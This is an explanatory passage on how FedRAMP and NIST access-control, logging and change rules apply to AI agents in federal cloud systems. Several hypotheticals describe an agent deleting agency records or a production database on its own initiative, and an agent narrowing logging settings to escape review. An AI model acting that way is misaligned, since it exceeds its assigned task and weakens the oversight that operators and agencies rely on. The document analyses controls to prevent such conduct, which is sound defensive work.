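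The definition of an incident is less helpful when an agent misuses a permission it properly holds. An event counts as an incident if it endangers information "without lawful authority" or violates a security policy. Suppose an agent has valid permission to delete an agency's records and does so without being asked. If the provider has a written rule that agents may act only within their assigned tasks, the deletion clearly violates it, and the provider probably has to report the incident because it affects federal data. Without such a rule, which could be a single sentence, the provider could argue that the agent was authorised.

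### Controls that no Rev5 class requires

FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* reproduces all 131 controls and enhancements in NIST's access control family, including those FedRAMP does not use. Two of the unused ones are especially relevant to agents.

AC-3(2), dual authorisation, requires two approvals for commands that the organisation selects. This control would stop one engineer or agent from deleting a production database alone. AC-2(6), dynamic privilege management, covers permissions that change while a system is running, so it comes closest to just-in-time grants and per-action decisions. No Rev5 class includes either control, not even Class D. All the classes also omit AC-4(9), which requires human review of selected information flows.

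A Class D provider could therefore give an agent a permanent role that allows it to delete a production database without a second approval. The provider would have to justify the role as necessary, log its use and review it periodically. AC-5 might lead the provider to split the work between two parties, but it lets the provider decide which duties to separate. NIST's catalogue includes two-person approval, but FedRAMP has not adopted that part of it, so vendors are wrong to sell it as a Rev5 requirement.

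Nothing prevents a provider from adopting these controls anyway, and an agency can ask for them, at least for a few irreversible operations.

### Just-in-time authorisation under 20x

The 20x route goes further than Rev5 on standing permissions. In indicator KSI-IAM-JIT of *Identity and Access Management* (2026), FedRAMP expects a provider to use and review a just-in-time authorisation model for "all user and non-user accounts and services". The model also has to follow least privilege and take account of both roles and attributes. An agent's identity is a non-user account, so the indicator covers it just as it covers an engineer's account.

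Two neighbouring indicators are easy to confuse with KSI-IAM-JIT. KSI-IAM-SNU covers how securely non-user accounts prove their identity. An agent that can fetch a new one-hour token at any time may do well on this indicator and still fail KSI-IAM-JIT, because its permission never ends. KSI-IAM-ELP aims to ensure that each "user or device" can reach only the resources it needs. It concerns resources more than actions, so an agent that only needs to read a database may satisfy it even if the agent can also delete the database.

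FedRAMP lists related SP 800-53 controls under each indicator. The list for KSI-IAM-JIT includes AC-5, AC-6(7), AC-6(9), AC-17(4) and, since 13 October 2026, AU-10. It also includes dynamic privilege management, although no Rev5 class requires that control. No indicator lists dual authorisation. The lists seem to be a guide to what the indicators mean rather than additional obligations, because FedRAMP calls the controls "related" and tells providers in its guidance to demonstrate a capability instead of ticking off requirements.

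### Whether a just-in-time role is enough

A provider's agent might request a role, receive it for 15 minutes and be able to use all its permissions without a further check on arguments or purpose. This arrangement probably satisfies the just-in-time part of KSI-IAM-JIT, which applies to accounts and services, not to individual actions. FedRAMP does not define "just-in-time" and says that undefined terms have their plain meaning, which fits a role granted when needed and removed afterwards well. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* also tells providers that it is "intentionally vague" about the activities it expects and mostly does not mandate particular implementations.

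FedRAMP's phrase "just in time" probably does not require a decision on the arguments of every call. Such a requirement would be a large and expensive change for providers, and it would be odd to introduce it with so general a phrase. An advocate of per-action checks could argue that authorisation given 14 minutes before an action is not really just in time, and dynamic privilege management, one of the related controls, gives this reading some support.

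The requirement for least privilege is a bigger obstacle. If an agent needs to restart one server and receives an administrator role for 15 minutes, the grant is just in time but not least-privileged. The provider can fix this with a narrower role, or with a condition that limits restarts to servers tagged as staging. Such a condition would also help satisfy the reference to attributes. A per-action check can also narrow the agent's access, but it is necessary only in some cases, such as when the limit depends on the amount of a refund.

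The indicator does not require approval either. An agent that can grant itself a role whenever it asks, as some Google Cloud entitlements allow, could meet the wording without anyone reviewing its reasons. An assessor might still rightly object that access an agent can always obtain amounts to standing access.

Providers may find the word "all" hardest to satisfy for their existing automation. A nightly backup program with permanent permission to read one database does not fit a just-in-time model, even if it is harmless. Microsoft does not offer eligible Azure roles to software identities, so a provider on Azure would need some other way to grant and remove access for those identities. Because FedRAMP is vague, providers can explain why a narrow standing permission is reasonable, but nobody can be sure in advance which explanations FedRAMP will accept.

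Providers will have to support their answers with measurements. A provider could report any of the following for its agents.

| Measurement | What a good result would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in which agents held a privileged role outside a grant | Agents have no standing privileged access | How broad the grants are |
| Share of the granted permissions that agents used | Grants are close to what tasks need | Harmful use of a necessary permission |
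| Share of deletions that match a request | Agents rarely delete things on their own initiative | Whether the request really meant that deletion |

A provider could have excellent figures on the first line and poor ones on the second. For example, an agent that receives the 42-permission role anew for each task holds no standing access but leaves most of the role's permissions unused. An agency comparing two providers should therefore ask for the figures on both lines, not just the hours.

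The indicator also calls for persistent review, a term FedRAMP does define. Persistent activities recur over a long period but may be irregular and include gaps, as long as the provider intends and documents them and always knows the current status. The definition sets no maximum gap. A provider could, for example, check its agents' access every hour during a migration and every week afterwards.

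### Logs and changes under 20x

FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) includes several indicators on logging. KSI-MLA-LET requires a list of the resources and event types to log, and a recurring review to make sure the logging happens. The review should catch an agent that narrows the logging settings while leaving the log switched on. KSI-MLA-OSM requires central, tamper-resistant logging, and KSI-MLA-RVL requires persistent review of the logs. As in Rev5, none of them requires a log to show why an agent acted or who asked it to.

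FedRAMP restricts what a provider can use as evidence. It defines "deterministic telemetry" as verifiable data that comes directly from an authoritative source and that someone else could reproduce. Output from generative models does not qualify. A cloud log entry or a policy engine's record of a refusal could therefore qualify, but not an agent's account of its own work or a model's summary of the log. The summary could still help a reviewer decide which entries to read.

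KSI-CMT-RMV may do more to limit agents than any of the logging indicators. Under it, providers should make changes by redeploying version-controlled resources instead of modifying live ones, "wherever reasonable". An agent can then edit code and let a pipeline apply the change, so the agent doesn't need administrator access to the live system. The pipeline does need that access, so it becomes the powerful identity to protect, like AWS's access broker, and someone has to review the code properly.

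Another indicator, KSI-IAM-SUS, requires the provider to disable or otherwise secure privileged accounts after suspicious activity. It would help against an attacker who stays in control of an agent for an hour, but not against a single destructive request like the one at PocketOS.

Changes to the agent fall under FedRAMP's rules on significant changes. A change that introduces substantive new security risks is "transformative", and an assessor has to examine it in depth, while an "adaptive" change needs less scrutiny. Giving an agent its first permission to delete federal data looks transformative. Replacing its model with a newer version is harder to classify, because the permissions stay the same but the agent may use them differently. The definitions do not mention models, so the provider has to choose and defend the classification.

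### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST may eventually provide more specific rules in the "overlays" it is preparing for SP 800-53. An overlay adapts the general controls to a particular kind of system. It could, for example, explain what least privilege means for an agent whose actions nobody can list in advance.

NIST published a concept paper for the overlays in August 2025 under the name COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems). On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project COSIS (Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems). The change follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". "SI agent" in new government documents therefore means the same as "AI agent" in older ones and does not imply superhuman ability. NIST has not altered its earlier publications, so readers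 will encounter both terms. SP 800-53 also uses "SI" for its system and information integrity controls, so "SI-4" refers to a control in that family and is unrelated to AI.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five proposed subjects for overlays, including single agents and systems of several agents. The downloadable draft text is an annotated outline from January 2026 on predictive AI (models that make forecasts or classifications). That outline is an early step towards a public draft, and the agent overlays do not appear to have reached this stage.

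NIST's project on agent identity is also at an early stage. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds practical demonstrations with industry, runs the project, which began with the concept paper by Booth and colleagues. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". NCCoE has released a summary of the comments it received and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. It has not yet decided whether a demonstration is the best response, and it will use the comments to draft a project description.

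Even finished overlays would not automatically bind cloud providers. NIST describes them as guidelines, so FedRAMP would have to adopt them or refer to them in its own rules. The current rules expire by the end of 2028, and FedRAMP could make this change in the new versions it expects to issue before then. In the meantime, providers and assessors have to decide for themselves how phrases such as "processes acting on behalf of users" and "non-user accounts" apply to agents.
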